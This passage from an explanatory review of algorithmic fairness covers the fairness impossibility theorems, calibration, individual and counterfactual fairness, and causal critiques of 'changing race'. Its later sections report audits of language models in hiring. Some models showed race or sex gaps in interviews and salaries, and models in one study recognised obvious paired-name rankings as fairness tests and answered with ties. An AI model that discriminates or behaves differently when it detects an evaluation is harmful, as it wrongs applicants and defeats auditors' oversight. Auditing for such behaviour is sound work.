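If groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their flag rates can be equal only if TPR = FPR, which means the tool flags people with the outcome as often as people without it. Bargh and colleagues reach the same result and conclude that auditors should compare base rates before relying on demographic parity. Calibration rules out demographic parity more directly. A calibrated score averages to the group's base rate, so two groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores.

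The size of these conflicts varies a great deal. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for white defendants as it had for Black defendants, it would have given a high score to 59% of Black and 56% of white defendants, which is nearly demographic parity. This 3-point gap is the 12-point difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is only 0.27 because COMPAS is a rather weak predictor. The gap in precision would have been four times as large, at 63% for Black and 51% for white defendants. A court could therefore have had equal error rates and near demographic parity, but only if a high score implied a different probability of reoffending for each group.

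### Why adding more criteria does not help

Even apart from the conflicts between some criteria, *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can prove a system fair. The sense of "fair" in this result needs some care.

Many criteria compare the average of some quantity between two groups. For demographic parity, the quantity is 1 for a flagged person and 0 for everyone else. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction and is met if that distance is zero. A list of ten criteria covers at most ten independent directions. If the groups' data differ at all, the arrow has some length, so even if all ten criteria are met, a criterion that measures along the arrow itself fails. Adding that criterion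 to the list does not help, because the same argument applies to the longer list.

For example, two groups of applicants can have the same average income even if one contains many rich and many poor people and the other mostly people in between. We would find a large difference between the groups if we compared the spread of their incomes, but none if we compared only the averages.

Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal. It covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. Similar versions apply to equal error rates and calibration, but the theorem doesn't cover individual or causal criteria. It also assumes that the number of possible criteria is unlimited. If only combinations of, say, twenty quantities matter, twenty criteria are enough to check them all.

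Under this theorem's definition, a system is fair only if the groups' data are identical in every respect. Few people would call a lender unfair merely because incomes are more spread out in one group, and the criterion that fails may be one that nobody has a moral reason to care about. The theorem shows that a checklist cannot prove two groups alike, but a difference between groups does not establish that a lender has wronged anyone. In practice, a few well-chosen criteria can also capture most of the difference. In the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after applying the best two criteria was too small to measure. Matsui Smola and Smola themselves recommend choosing criteria deliberately for the people a system affects.

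### When people respond to the rule

All of these proofs take the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption. In their model, people decide whether to comply with some requirement, such as paying tax, knowing that an imperfect system will then judge them. Complying has a personal cost, c, which varies from person to person. A favourable decision is worth r. Here TPR is the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies, and FPR the chance for someone who does not. A person complies if

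r × (TPR − FPR) ≥ c

The base rate is the share of people who comply, so whoever sets r can change it. Penn and Patty first make the error rates equal, partly by randomising decisions, and then set r separately for each group so that both groups comply at the same rate. Groups with equal base rates and equal error rates have identical four-cell tables, so predictive parity also holds.

The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. In one of the paper's examples, the burden of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, centred on 0 for the first group and on 1 for the second. If complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points, and that decision is worth 1 to everybody, 69% of the first group and 31% of the second will comply. To bring the second group up to 69%, the same decision must be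 worth 3 to its members.

Unequal rewards are unavoidable when complying is systematically harder for one group, as in this example. In other cases equal rewards are possible, but sometimes only under a rule that discourages people from complying. A rule can give both groups equal rewards without discouraging either from complying only if there is some cost, zero or higher, that the same share of each group can meet.

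This solution suits taxes or safety inspections better than bail. It works only if people know the rule and can respond to it, which is why Penn and Patty exclude past crimes and medical diagnoses. The authority must also be allowed to vary the consequences by group. Fines scaled to income are a familiar precedent, but a court that gave people with the same score different consequences depending on their race would be hard to defend as fair.

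### The case for calibration alone

If the criteria cannot all be met, perhaps some of them were never requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven criteria and argues that only calibration could be one. His argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
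2. A predictor that reads each person's chance from a label on their coin is perfectly fair.
3. That predictor can violate every criterion on the list except calibration.

He imagines that each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

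| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Share predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The predictor violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. It must be calibrated, because its scores are the true chances. Hedden also argues for calibration directly. If a score of 0.7 means a different risk for each group, anyone who uses the score properly has to take group membership into account. He does not think calibration is enough for fairness. The lender in the previous section, for example, achieved calibration by giving everyone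 their group's average.

The arithmetic is correct, and one counterexample does refute a claim that a criterion is always necessary, but what follows for real groups is disputed. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues. They argue that a coin's label describes only that coin, while a machine-learning model predicts what one person will do from what many other people did. Judging someone by other people's behaviour therefore needs a moral justification that reading a label does not. On this view, the coin case leaves open whether the other criteria are necessary for predictions based on other people's behaviour.

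This reply does not cover Hedden's second version of the case, which takes any perfectly calibrated predictor of a real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and randomly assigns the people it scores to two rooms. The predictor could have learned from many people's records. The error rates may still differ between the rooms, but nobody suffers because of their room.

The rooms are a weaker point in Hedden's argument. Being in a particular room doesn't give anyone a worse job or a longer arrest record, whereas Hedden acknowledges that race and gender do affect the features a predictor uses. This difference matters on Lazar and Stone's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without an unreasonable loss to others. The coin predictor meets this standard because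 nobody could improve it, but the model of a lender that has collected little data about one group may not. Checking calibration would not reveal the problem, because a score based on poor data can still be calibrated.

Hu (2025) disputes that a calibrated score means the same for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, a score may be calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, but unless it is perfectly accurate, it cannot be calibrated for every group they belong to. Suppose that 100 people in each of two racial groups have a score of 0.4 for default risk. In each group, half are renters, 60% of whom default, and half are homeowners, 20% of whom default. The score is calibrated by race, since 40 people in each group default, but it is 0.2 too low for renters and 0.2 too high for homeowners.

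Dividing the same people in other ways would show similar gaps. In the extreme case, the people with a score of 0.4 who will default form a group with a default rate of 100%. Eva (2022), who also judges fairness by how well scores reflect the facts, accepts that no score is calibrated for all groups but says that people care only about significant ones, such as those based on race and sex. That is reasonable, but the claim that a score "means the same thing" does not explain why race matters and renting does not. Some other moral reason is needed to explain the difference, and it may also favour other criteria.

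### The case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not a sign of unfairness. Any procedure based on predictions exposes people to the risk of a wrong decision. In his view, a fair procedure gives proper weight to those people's interests by setting the right threshold for action. Once the threshold is right, people with the same risk should receive the same decision, which requires calibrated scores. But when base rates differ, he argues, the only way to equalise false positive rates is to use a different threshold for each group. Some people would then receive a worse decision than others with the same risk.

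His example is a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers do not know people's heights, so they measure their strides and exclude everyone with a stride above a certain length. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Among people short enough to go, the organisers wrongly exclude 20 of 100 women and 40 of 80 men, so the false positive rates are 20% for women and 50% for men. Yet they have not overestimated any man's height relative to a woman's. To equalise the rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall.

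The criterion also applies in the same way whether being flagged helps or harms a person. Long imagines a programme that gives cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would require a much higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

Long overstates the effect of base rates when he says that, with a calibrated score and a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate will always have the higher false positive rate. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. One group has a base rate of 60% and a score that predicts perfectly, so its false positive rate is zero. Another group has a base rate of 55% and everyone in it scores 0.55, so the tool flags them all and the false positive rate is 100%. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on its average. Better information can therefore reduce a gap in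 error rates without setting different thresholds for each group, as Hardt and colleagues hoped.

The same fact supports a more general objection to comparing error rates. In the borrower table, the tool flags 100 of the 500 reliable borrowers in group A, a false positive rate of 20%. Suppose 500 more people from group A apply, all wealthy and almost certain to repay, and the lender clears them all. The false positive rate falls to 10%, although the lender treats the first 1,000 applicants as before. Economists and computer scientists call this the problem of infra-marginality. To find out whether a lender treats the groups differently, an auditor would compare applicants close to the threshold, whose outcomes depend on where the lender sets it.

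This objection weakens equal false positive rates as a test of how a lender sets its threshold, but it is a weaker answer to a reliable borrower who cannot get a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay have trouble showing it, and a common threshold does not help them. Long allows different thresholds when a mistake harms one group more than another, for instance when high bail is a heavier burden on a group that is already disadvantaged. His reason is the harm the errors do, and he would not adjust a threshold merely to make the rates match.

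### Average scores and equal care

Eva tries to define fairness between groups more exactly with a criterion called base rate tracking, which requires each group's average score to reflect its base rate. In his view, scores that rate two groups the same are unfair if the groups' real risks differ. Every calibrated score meets this criterion, because its average for each group equals that group's base rate.

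Base rate tracking is much weaker than calibration, but it still conflicts with equal average scores for people with the same outcome. A group's average score is x + p × (y − x), where p is the group's base rate, x is the average score of members without the outcome, and y is the average score of members with it. If x and y are the same in both groups, the gap between the groups' average scores is the gap between their base rates multiplied by y − x. Base rate tracking requires these two gaps to be equal, so if the base rates differ, y − x must be 1. Because scores run from 0 to 1, the prediction must again be perfect.

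The criterion concerns only averages, so a careless or malicious lender can satisfy it. In group A, the tool flags 500 people, 80% of whom default, and clears 500, 20% of whom default. A lender could swap the scores, giving 0.2 to the riskier half and 0.8 to the safer half, and the average would still be 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions the underlying intuition, because airports screen everyone's bags even though some people are riskier than others, and most people think that is fair. But screening is a decision, and an airport can treat everyone alike while estimating their risks accurately. The example is therefore a stronger objection to acting on every difference in risk than to measuring those differences.

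Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness requires equal care for each group, and that the balance between the two kinds of error can indicate how much an institution cares. An institution that cares more about not jailing harmless people (false positives) will be willing to release a larger number of dangerous people (false negatives). If its false positives outnumber its false negatives in one group and the reverse is true in another, it may care less about wrongly jailing members of the first. In ProPublica's data, there were 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of about three to two. Among white defendants, there were 349 and 461, or about three to four.

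The ratio is hard to interpret because it also depends on base rates. If a tool had false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups of borrowers, it would produce 100 false positives and 100 false negatives in group A, but 160 and 40 in group B. Hellman (2020) therefore treats an unequal ratio as only suggestive of unfairness, and Babic and Johnson King likewise call it prima facie evidence. On that reading, the coin case doesn't refute the proposal. The ratio of error rates is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, but anyone who knew how the predictor worked would dismiss this difference as evidence of unfairness.

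### Criteria as evidence of unfairness

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, extends this approach to all the group criteria. An auditor who calls a system unfair because it fails a criterion treats that criterion as necessary for fairness, and an engineer who trains a model to meet a criterion and then calls it fair treats the criterion as sufficient. Fleisher argues that there are counterexamples to both uses of every criterion, so none is necessary or sufficient. Failing a criterion may still be evidence of unfairness, depending on what people know about the system and its use.

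The impossibility theorems no longer seem paradoxical when the group criteria are treated as evidence of fairness, because evidence often conflicts. If fairness were instead defined by two criteria that cannot both hold, it would be impossible.

It also gives a way to weigh ProPublica's findings. A fact is good evidence of unfairness only if it is more likely when the tool is unfair than when it is fair. Given the recorded base rates, false positive rates would have differed by about 17 points even if COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had caught the same share of reoffenders in each. On its own, the observed 21-point gap is therefore weak evidence against the tool. ProPublica also compared defendants of the same age and sex, with similar charges and criminal histories and the same later outcome, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to have a score of 5 or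 more. This is better evidence, because a difference in base rates cannot explain it as easily. It is not conclusive, since the COMPAS questionnaire also covers other things, including work and housing.

The drawback is that someone has to weigh the evidence. A regulator can check whether two groups' false positive rates are within five points of each other, but weighing evidence takes knowledge of the system that often only its developer has, and the developer benefits if the explanation is innocent. A fixed rule may be cruder but harder to evade. Fleisher's account seems right about what the criteria can establish, but it leaves open who should have to explain a gap.

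### Does the conflict make fairness impossible?

Green and Hu (2018) object to the name "impossibility of fairness", calling it "mistaking the map for the territory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The theorems show that certain statistics cannot be equal at the same time, but whether fairness requires them to be equal is a moral question.

They are right about the name, but Kleinberg and colleagues claimed something more modest. They wrote that, outside a few special cases, any set of risk scores is open to reasonable criticism for bias, and they declined to say which criticism should prevail. Their theorem still matters in practice, because a company that promises a court both calibrated scores and equal error rates cannot deliver them unless the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

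The objection is stronger against what the theorems leave out. They start from two groups with different base rates and cover only what a predictor can do about the difference, so the options are all ways of distributing errors. A government has other options, and Hedden, who defends calibrated prediction, says reparations, criminal justice reform and changes to the tax code may do more than altering the predictor. The theorems also hold whether or not the recorded base rates are accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about where the labels come from, and in the COMPAS data the label is a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as on the defendant.

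## Individual criteria: similar people and what-if comparisons

Individual fairness compares a person with others who are similar for the purpose at hand, while counterfactual fairness compares a person with the same person in an imagined world where their race or sex was different. Neither compares predictions with recorded outcomes, but both still depend on evidence from the same unequal past that shaped those outcomes, because somebody has to measure how similar people are or work out what race and sex cause.

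### Similar people, similar chances

According to Dwork and colleagues, a system is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of chances the system gives person x, one for each outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. The distance between two people for the task in question is d. If the only outcomes are admission and rejection, D can be the difference between two admission chances. The admission chances of two applicants at a distance of 0.01 may then differ by at most one percentage point.

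The definition uses chances because a strict cut-off treats people just above and just below it very differently. Suppose a college measures the distance between applicants as the difference in their SAT scores divided by 500. If it admits everyone with 1500 or more and nobody else, it fails, because applicants with 1490 and 1500 are only 0.02 apart but their chances of admission differ by 100 percentage points. To pass, the college would have to raise the chance of admission gradually with the score and admit partly by lottery. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, mentions a similar complaint from Johnson and Jordan, that treating like cases alike would forbid sharp limits such as a minimum driving age.

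The result then depends on d. Suppose applicant x, from group A, has an SAT score of 1500 and applicant y, from group B, has 1600. The college gives x a 60% chance of admission and y a 75% chance.

| Distance measure | Distance between x and y | Difference in chances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 0.15 | Passes |
| Scores after adding 100 points for group A | 0 / 500 = 0 | 0.15 | Fails |

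The adjusted measure follows an example in Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), where an admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points. Dwork and colleagues allow such adjustments and note that some admissions offices already add points for disadvantaged students.

The two measures can also disagree the other way round. Suppose z, from group B, has the same 1500 score as x, and the college gives x a 75% chance and z 60%. The college fails on raw scores, where the two applicants are identical, but passes on adjusted scores, where they are 0.20 apart. The criterion limits only the size of the difference in chances, so it doesn't require the better applicant to have the better chance. A college that preferred x to y by 15 percentage points would also pass on raw scores.

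### What goes into the distance

Dwork and colleagues say that the similarity measure d should ideally reflect who is truly similar, or otherwise society's best current approximation. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They say that obtaining such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

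A college or an employer would naturally build the similarity measure from test scores, references and work records, all of which reflect how people were treated in the past. Binns points out that some applicants' parents can pay for expensive test preparation. Research cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) finds that letters of recommendation tend to describe women as warm and men as decisive. A gap in a work record may mean that an employer refused to hire the applicant because of her race. If the measure uses these records without correction, it can rate two equally able people as very different because one of them faced discrimination, and the criterion then permits the system to treat them differently.

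*Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork and colleagues, is named for the possible remedy of using knowledge about groups when measuring similarity. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) takes this further and compares people as they would be in a fictitious world without discrimination. The 100 points for group A are a crude version of the same idea. A serious version needs an estimate of how much discrimination changed each feature, which is much harder to obtain than the features themselves.

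Some researchers have tried to learn the similarity measure from data, for instance by clustering people with similar features. This spares policymakers from comparing every pair, but it doesn't correct for how history shaped the features. Others build the measure from human judgements. Binns describes a method in which a panel of ethical experts judges pairs of candidates. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) uses simpler questions, whether person i is more similar to j or to k, and fits a distance formula to the answers. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that answers are partly random, with more disagreement when the two options are nearly equal. These random errors average out if judges answer enough questions.

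Fleisher objects that people's errors are often systematic. If most judges undervalue degrees from historically Black universities, they will keep rating those graduates as too dissimilar from equally able graduates of other universities. Collecting more of their answers would make the measure more precise but no less biased.

### Objections to individual fairness

Fleisher has three further objections. A college that rejects everybody treats similar people similarly, and so does a court whose software raises every defendant's risk score by the same unjustified amount. People can rightly complain in both cases even though the system satisfies individual fairness, so the criterion cannot be the definition of fairness. It could still be a requirement for fairness, which is how most auditors would want to use it.

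The criterion also depends on moral judgements that it cannot supply. In one of Fleisher's examples, two applicants have similar grades and test scores and attended the same school, but one comes from a wealthier family. A model trained on past admissions scores the wealthier applicant 0.9 and the other 0.7. The model fails because their scores differ by 0.2, while the similarity measure, which ignores family wealth, puts them only 0.01 apart. That result depends mostly on somebody's earlier decision that it would be unfair to consider wealth.

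Finally, Fleisher argues that some values have no common scale. Suppose a college cannot say whether a gifted violinist or a gifted chemist is the better applicant. If they were equal, ten more SAT points would make the violinist the better applicant, yet the college may find the choice just as hard. Fleisher concludes that no distance can represent how similar such applicants are. This objection seems less damaging than the others, because a college could adopt a distance by convention, as it does when it sets a pass mark, and then defend that convention.

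An individual criterion is attractive in practice because its violations can be demonstrated. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any violation of such a criterion should produce finite evidence of unfairness. Under the definition of Dwork and colleagues, a single pair of people is enough evidence for someone who can see both scores and knows the distance measure, but a rejected applicant usually lacks that information.

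### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Binns thinks that group and individual fairness only appear to conflict, though researchers often present them as rivals. If a college equalises admission rates between groups, it may admit someone from group A, the lower-scoring group, and reject an applicant from another group who has higher scores. If the admissions panel believes that the gap in scores is due to discrimination, it can equalise the admission rates, or it can add 100 points to group A's scores and then treat similar applicants similarly. If it believes that the gap is due to people's own choices, it has no reason to do either. The disagreement is about the cause of the gap, and either kind of criterion can be applied in a way that fits either view.

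His point holds in the simplest case. Suppose every applicant in group A has a counterpart in group B with exactly 100 more points. On adjusted scores, the distance between the two is zero, so they must have the same chance of admission, and the groups must have equal admission rates. On raw scores, the distance is 0.20, so the groups' admission rates may differ by up to 20 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only if the people in one group are close, on the whole, to the people in the other.

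Real admissions panels have a harder problem, because the 100-point adjustment for group A is an average. It gives too much to an applicant from group A who had private tutors and too little to one who worked nights, and it gives nothing to an applicant from group B who also worked nights. A college can satisfy demographic parity without accounting for these differences, but a good distance measure would have to include them. So some conflict between demographic parity and individual fairness remains in practice, even if their principles agree.

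Neither individual criterion makes a system judge people purely on their own merits. As Binns notes, an individually fair model still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it too generalises from other people.

### The same person in a different group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, avoid the need to measure the distance between people. They call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. One of their examples is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents:

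race (G) → red car (X) ← aggressive driving (U) → accidents (Y)

In a hypothetical insurance example, aggressiveness causes drivers to have more accidents and to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer can see the car and the driver's race but not how aggressive the driver is.

Write Ŷ(g) for the prediction that a person would get as a member of group g. The criterion is

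P(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

for every prediction y, all features x, and every other group g′. Both sides concern the same person, who really belongs to g and has features x. The right-hand side imagines them in g′.

Kusner and colleagues calculate the imagined prediction in three steps. They infer the person's hidden background factors from what they can observe, change the group, and then work out everything that would follow. For example, say the redness of a driver's car is X = U + 2G, where U is a hidden background factor and G is 1 for the group that likes red cars and 0 for everyone else. A driver with G = 1 and X = 5 must have U = 3. With G = 0, the same driver would have chosen a car with X = 3.

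An insurer that charges $100 for each point of redness would charge this driver $500, but only $300 had the driver's race been different. This pricing rule fails the what-if test even though it doesn't use race. If the insurer instead charges $100 × (X − 2G), where X is redness and G is race, it subtracts the part of redness that race explains and charges the driver $300 in both cases. Fairness through unawareness would accept the first rule and reject the second, because only the second uses race.

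Kusner and colleagues' what-if test holds constant only what race does not cause. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) misstates it, saying that a loan decision should stay the same if the applicant's race were different and all other attributes remained constant. Under that version, the car would stay at X = 5 in both worlds. The insurer that ignores race would pass because it would charge $500 both times, while the insurer that corrects for race would fail because it would charge $300 and $500.

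One sure way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only facts that the protected attribute does not affect. Hardly anything on a loan application qualifies, since race can affect schooling, income and address. Kusner and colleagues therefore estimate background factors such as U and predict from those. Even an accurate prediction can be counterfactually unfair. In another of their examples, an employer refuses to hire a qualified person because of race, and that person then defaults on a loan. Race is one of the causes of the default, so a model that correctly predicts it would fail the criterion.

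What-if comparisons are independent of the record, but they rely heavily on theory. Nobody can observe how the driver's life would have gone in the imagined case, and the equation X = U + 2G was an assumption. Another modeller could fit the same data with different hidden factors and get a different result. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the modeller must choose which imagined worlds to consider and decide what makes one of them close to ours.

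Researchers also dispute how much the criterion adds. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity. The argument works if the background factors follow the same distribution in both groups. In that case, if every member of one group had belonged to the other, they would, as a group, have looked just like its real members. Predictions that do not change with group membership must therefore have the same distribution in both groups.

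An algorithm can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. A car insurer could charge high prices to the most aggressive half of drivers in one racial group and the least aggressive half in the other. This would satisfy demographic parity, but every driver's price would change if their race were different. Rosenblatt claims that a simple modification can make any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that the two criteria are not equivalent. It also acknowledges a limit of counterfactual fairness in admissions, where a disadvantaged applicant who gets a place may still be less likely to graduate because conditions outside the model have not changed.

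### Choosing the legitimate routes

Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of the protected attribute, including influences that many people would accept. Path-specific versions forbid only some. The standard example comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss at length. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments with few places for their many applicants. A causal diagram of the case has two routes:

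sex → admission

sex → choice of department → admission

An analyst isolates the direct route by imagining that an applicant's sex is different but their choice of department is the same. For the indirect route, the analyst keeps the applicant's sex the same and imagines that they applied to the department they would have chosen as a member of the other sex.

We can use mathematics to separate the routes, but not to decide which are fair. If applicants chose their departments freely, Berkeley may have done nothing wrong. But the university also decided how many places each department had, and someone who objects to that decision will not accept applicants' choice of department as an excuse.

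In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) applied the method to models that score résumés. They generated 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, using US population statistics so that education, experience, names and addresses varied with sex and race roughly as they do in reality. They counted education and work experience as legitimate routes, and names and addresses as illegitimate ones. Across 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute, both kinds of route had a measurable effect in 53. In six, a direct effect and an indirect effect cancelled out, so a comparison of average scores would have shown no difference.

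They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state the person's sex or race and had no photograph. A model given only a résumé can infer a person's sex only from its contents, so this "direct" effect must come from details that the two measured routes do not cover. Yu and colleagues say that classifying the routes is a moral and legal question, and that other classifications are possible. Their classification treats any gap that comes from education as acceptable, including a gap that began with unequal schools.

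### Paired résumés

An experimenter can measure one route without a causal model by changing a single detail of an application. In the best-known study of this kind, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a typically white or typically Black name. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a callback rate of 6.5% for Black-sounding names. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*). A later experiment with more than 83,000 applications to large US companies found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

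Tests like these don't need a record of who later did well in the job, so they avoid label bias. Randomly assigning the names also makes it unlikely that differences between the résumés explain the gap.

Gao and colleagues ran the test on fourteen language models. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, and answered yes or no on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview for a real job posting. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, a gap of 510 pairs or 2.1 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women.

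Results also depend on the setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to the hiring task, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates, and simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps.

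For salaries, Keita and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. They turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions each, one for each pairing of two sexes with six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. Differences by race were less consistent. However, the versions differed in wording as well as names, with words like "empathetic" in women's résumés and "decisive" in men's. When Keita and colleagues gave both sexes the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the expert.

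So a company could use a model that prefers women for interviews and still suggests lower pay for them, and testing only one of these decisions would miss what the model does in the other. The studies also tested different models. Keita and colleagues tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are old by 2026 standards.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. For interviews, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with a plausible range from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 points in the other.

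When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four identical applications under names of different races, the models always declared a tie. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie in such an obvious test therefore reveals little about how a model would treat ordinary applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran instead based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models seldom recognised as a test unless the question suggested it. In those rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, though chance could explain the difference between the two.

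### "The same person, but of another race"

It is not obvious what a name swap changes. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the profiles for Vohra and Ravikiran, warns that names also suggest social class and that some signal race more strongly than others. Better names could reduce these problems, but they would not answer Kohler-Hausmann's (2019) objection, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, that race is not a separate trait an experimenter can change.

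Kohler-Hausmann challenges a common legal and scientific view of discrimination. In a 2020 decision quoted by Mossé and colleagues, the US Supreme Court described a test for it: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Kohler-Hausmann asks what the one thing would be. Most scholars accept that racial categories come from social history, including slavery, immigration law and segregated housing and schools, and not from biology. On that view, being Black in the United States is partly a matter of having certain relations to neighbourhoods, schools and employers, so an experimenter could not change a person's race and keep everything else the same.

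Mossé and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an applicant called Jamal who attended Howard University, a historically Black institution. If we imagine him as white but keep his name and university, those details no longer mean the same thing to an employer, but if we change them too, we are changing more than his race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument against causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one causal link can be changed without disturbing the others. The Berkeley analysis relies on this assumption when it changes an applicant's sex but leaves the link between departments and admission unchanged. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so an arrow from "sex" to one of these features treats a part of sex as an effect of it.

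Whatever we think of the metaphysics, a comparison can miss a disparity when it holds fixed something that links race to the outcome. Suppose a lender approves 30% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 80% from another, whatever their race. Because of past segregation, 80 of 100 Black applicants live in the first neighbourhood and 80 of 100 white applicants live in the second. The lender approves 24 + 16 = 40 of the Black applicants and 6 + 64 = 70 of the white ones. A paired test that sends two applications from the same address, differing only in race, will find no difference. Holding the school fixed or controlling for occupation in a study of pay can also hide such a link.

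Kohler-Hausmann would keep paired tests, and says they can certainly produce evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade us because we already believe that people with the same credentials deserve the same response, whatever their race. She considers an action discriminatory if it relies on or reproduces the social meaning of a category in a morally objectionable way. To recognise discrimination, we therefore need an account of how the category works in a particular society and a view of what is fair, and experiments don't supply either.

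Mossé and colleagues survey several replies from causal modellers. Greiner and Rubin (2011) study perceived race, because an experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant without changing the applicant's life. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also challenge this approach in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. Sen and Wasow (2016) divide race into components, such as name or neighbourhood, and look for discrimination that operates through any of them. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger says that experiments can detect discrimination by changing a signal of race, without changing race itself. He grants that deciding what counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral matter.

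Mossé and colleagues think none of these replies fully solves the problem. They treat race as a higher-level description of many lower-level facts, and compare it to redness in the case of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. An object can't change from red to blue without changing shade, but its redness still explains the pecking. Similarly, a person's race can't change without changing some of the facts that make it up, but race can still cause worse treatment.

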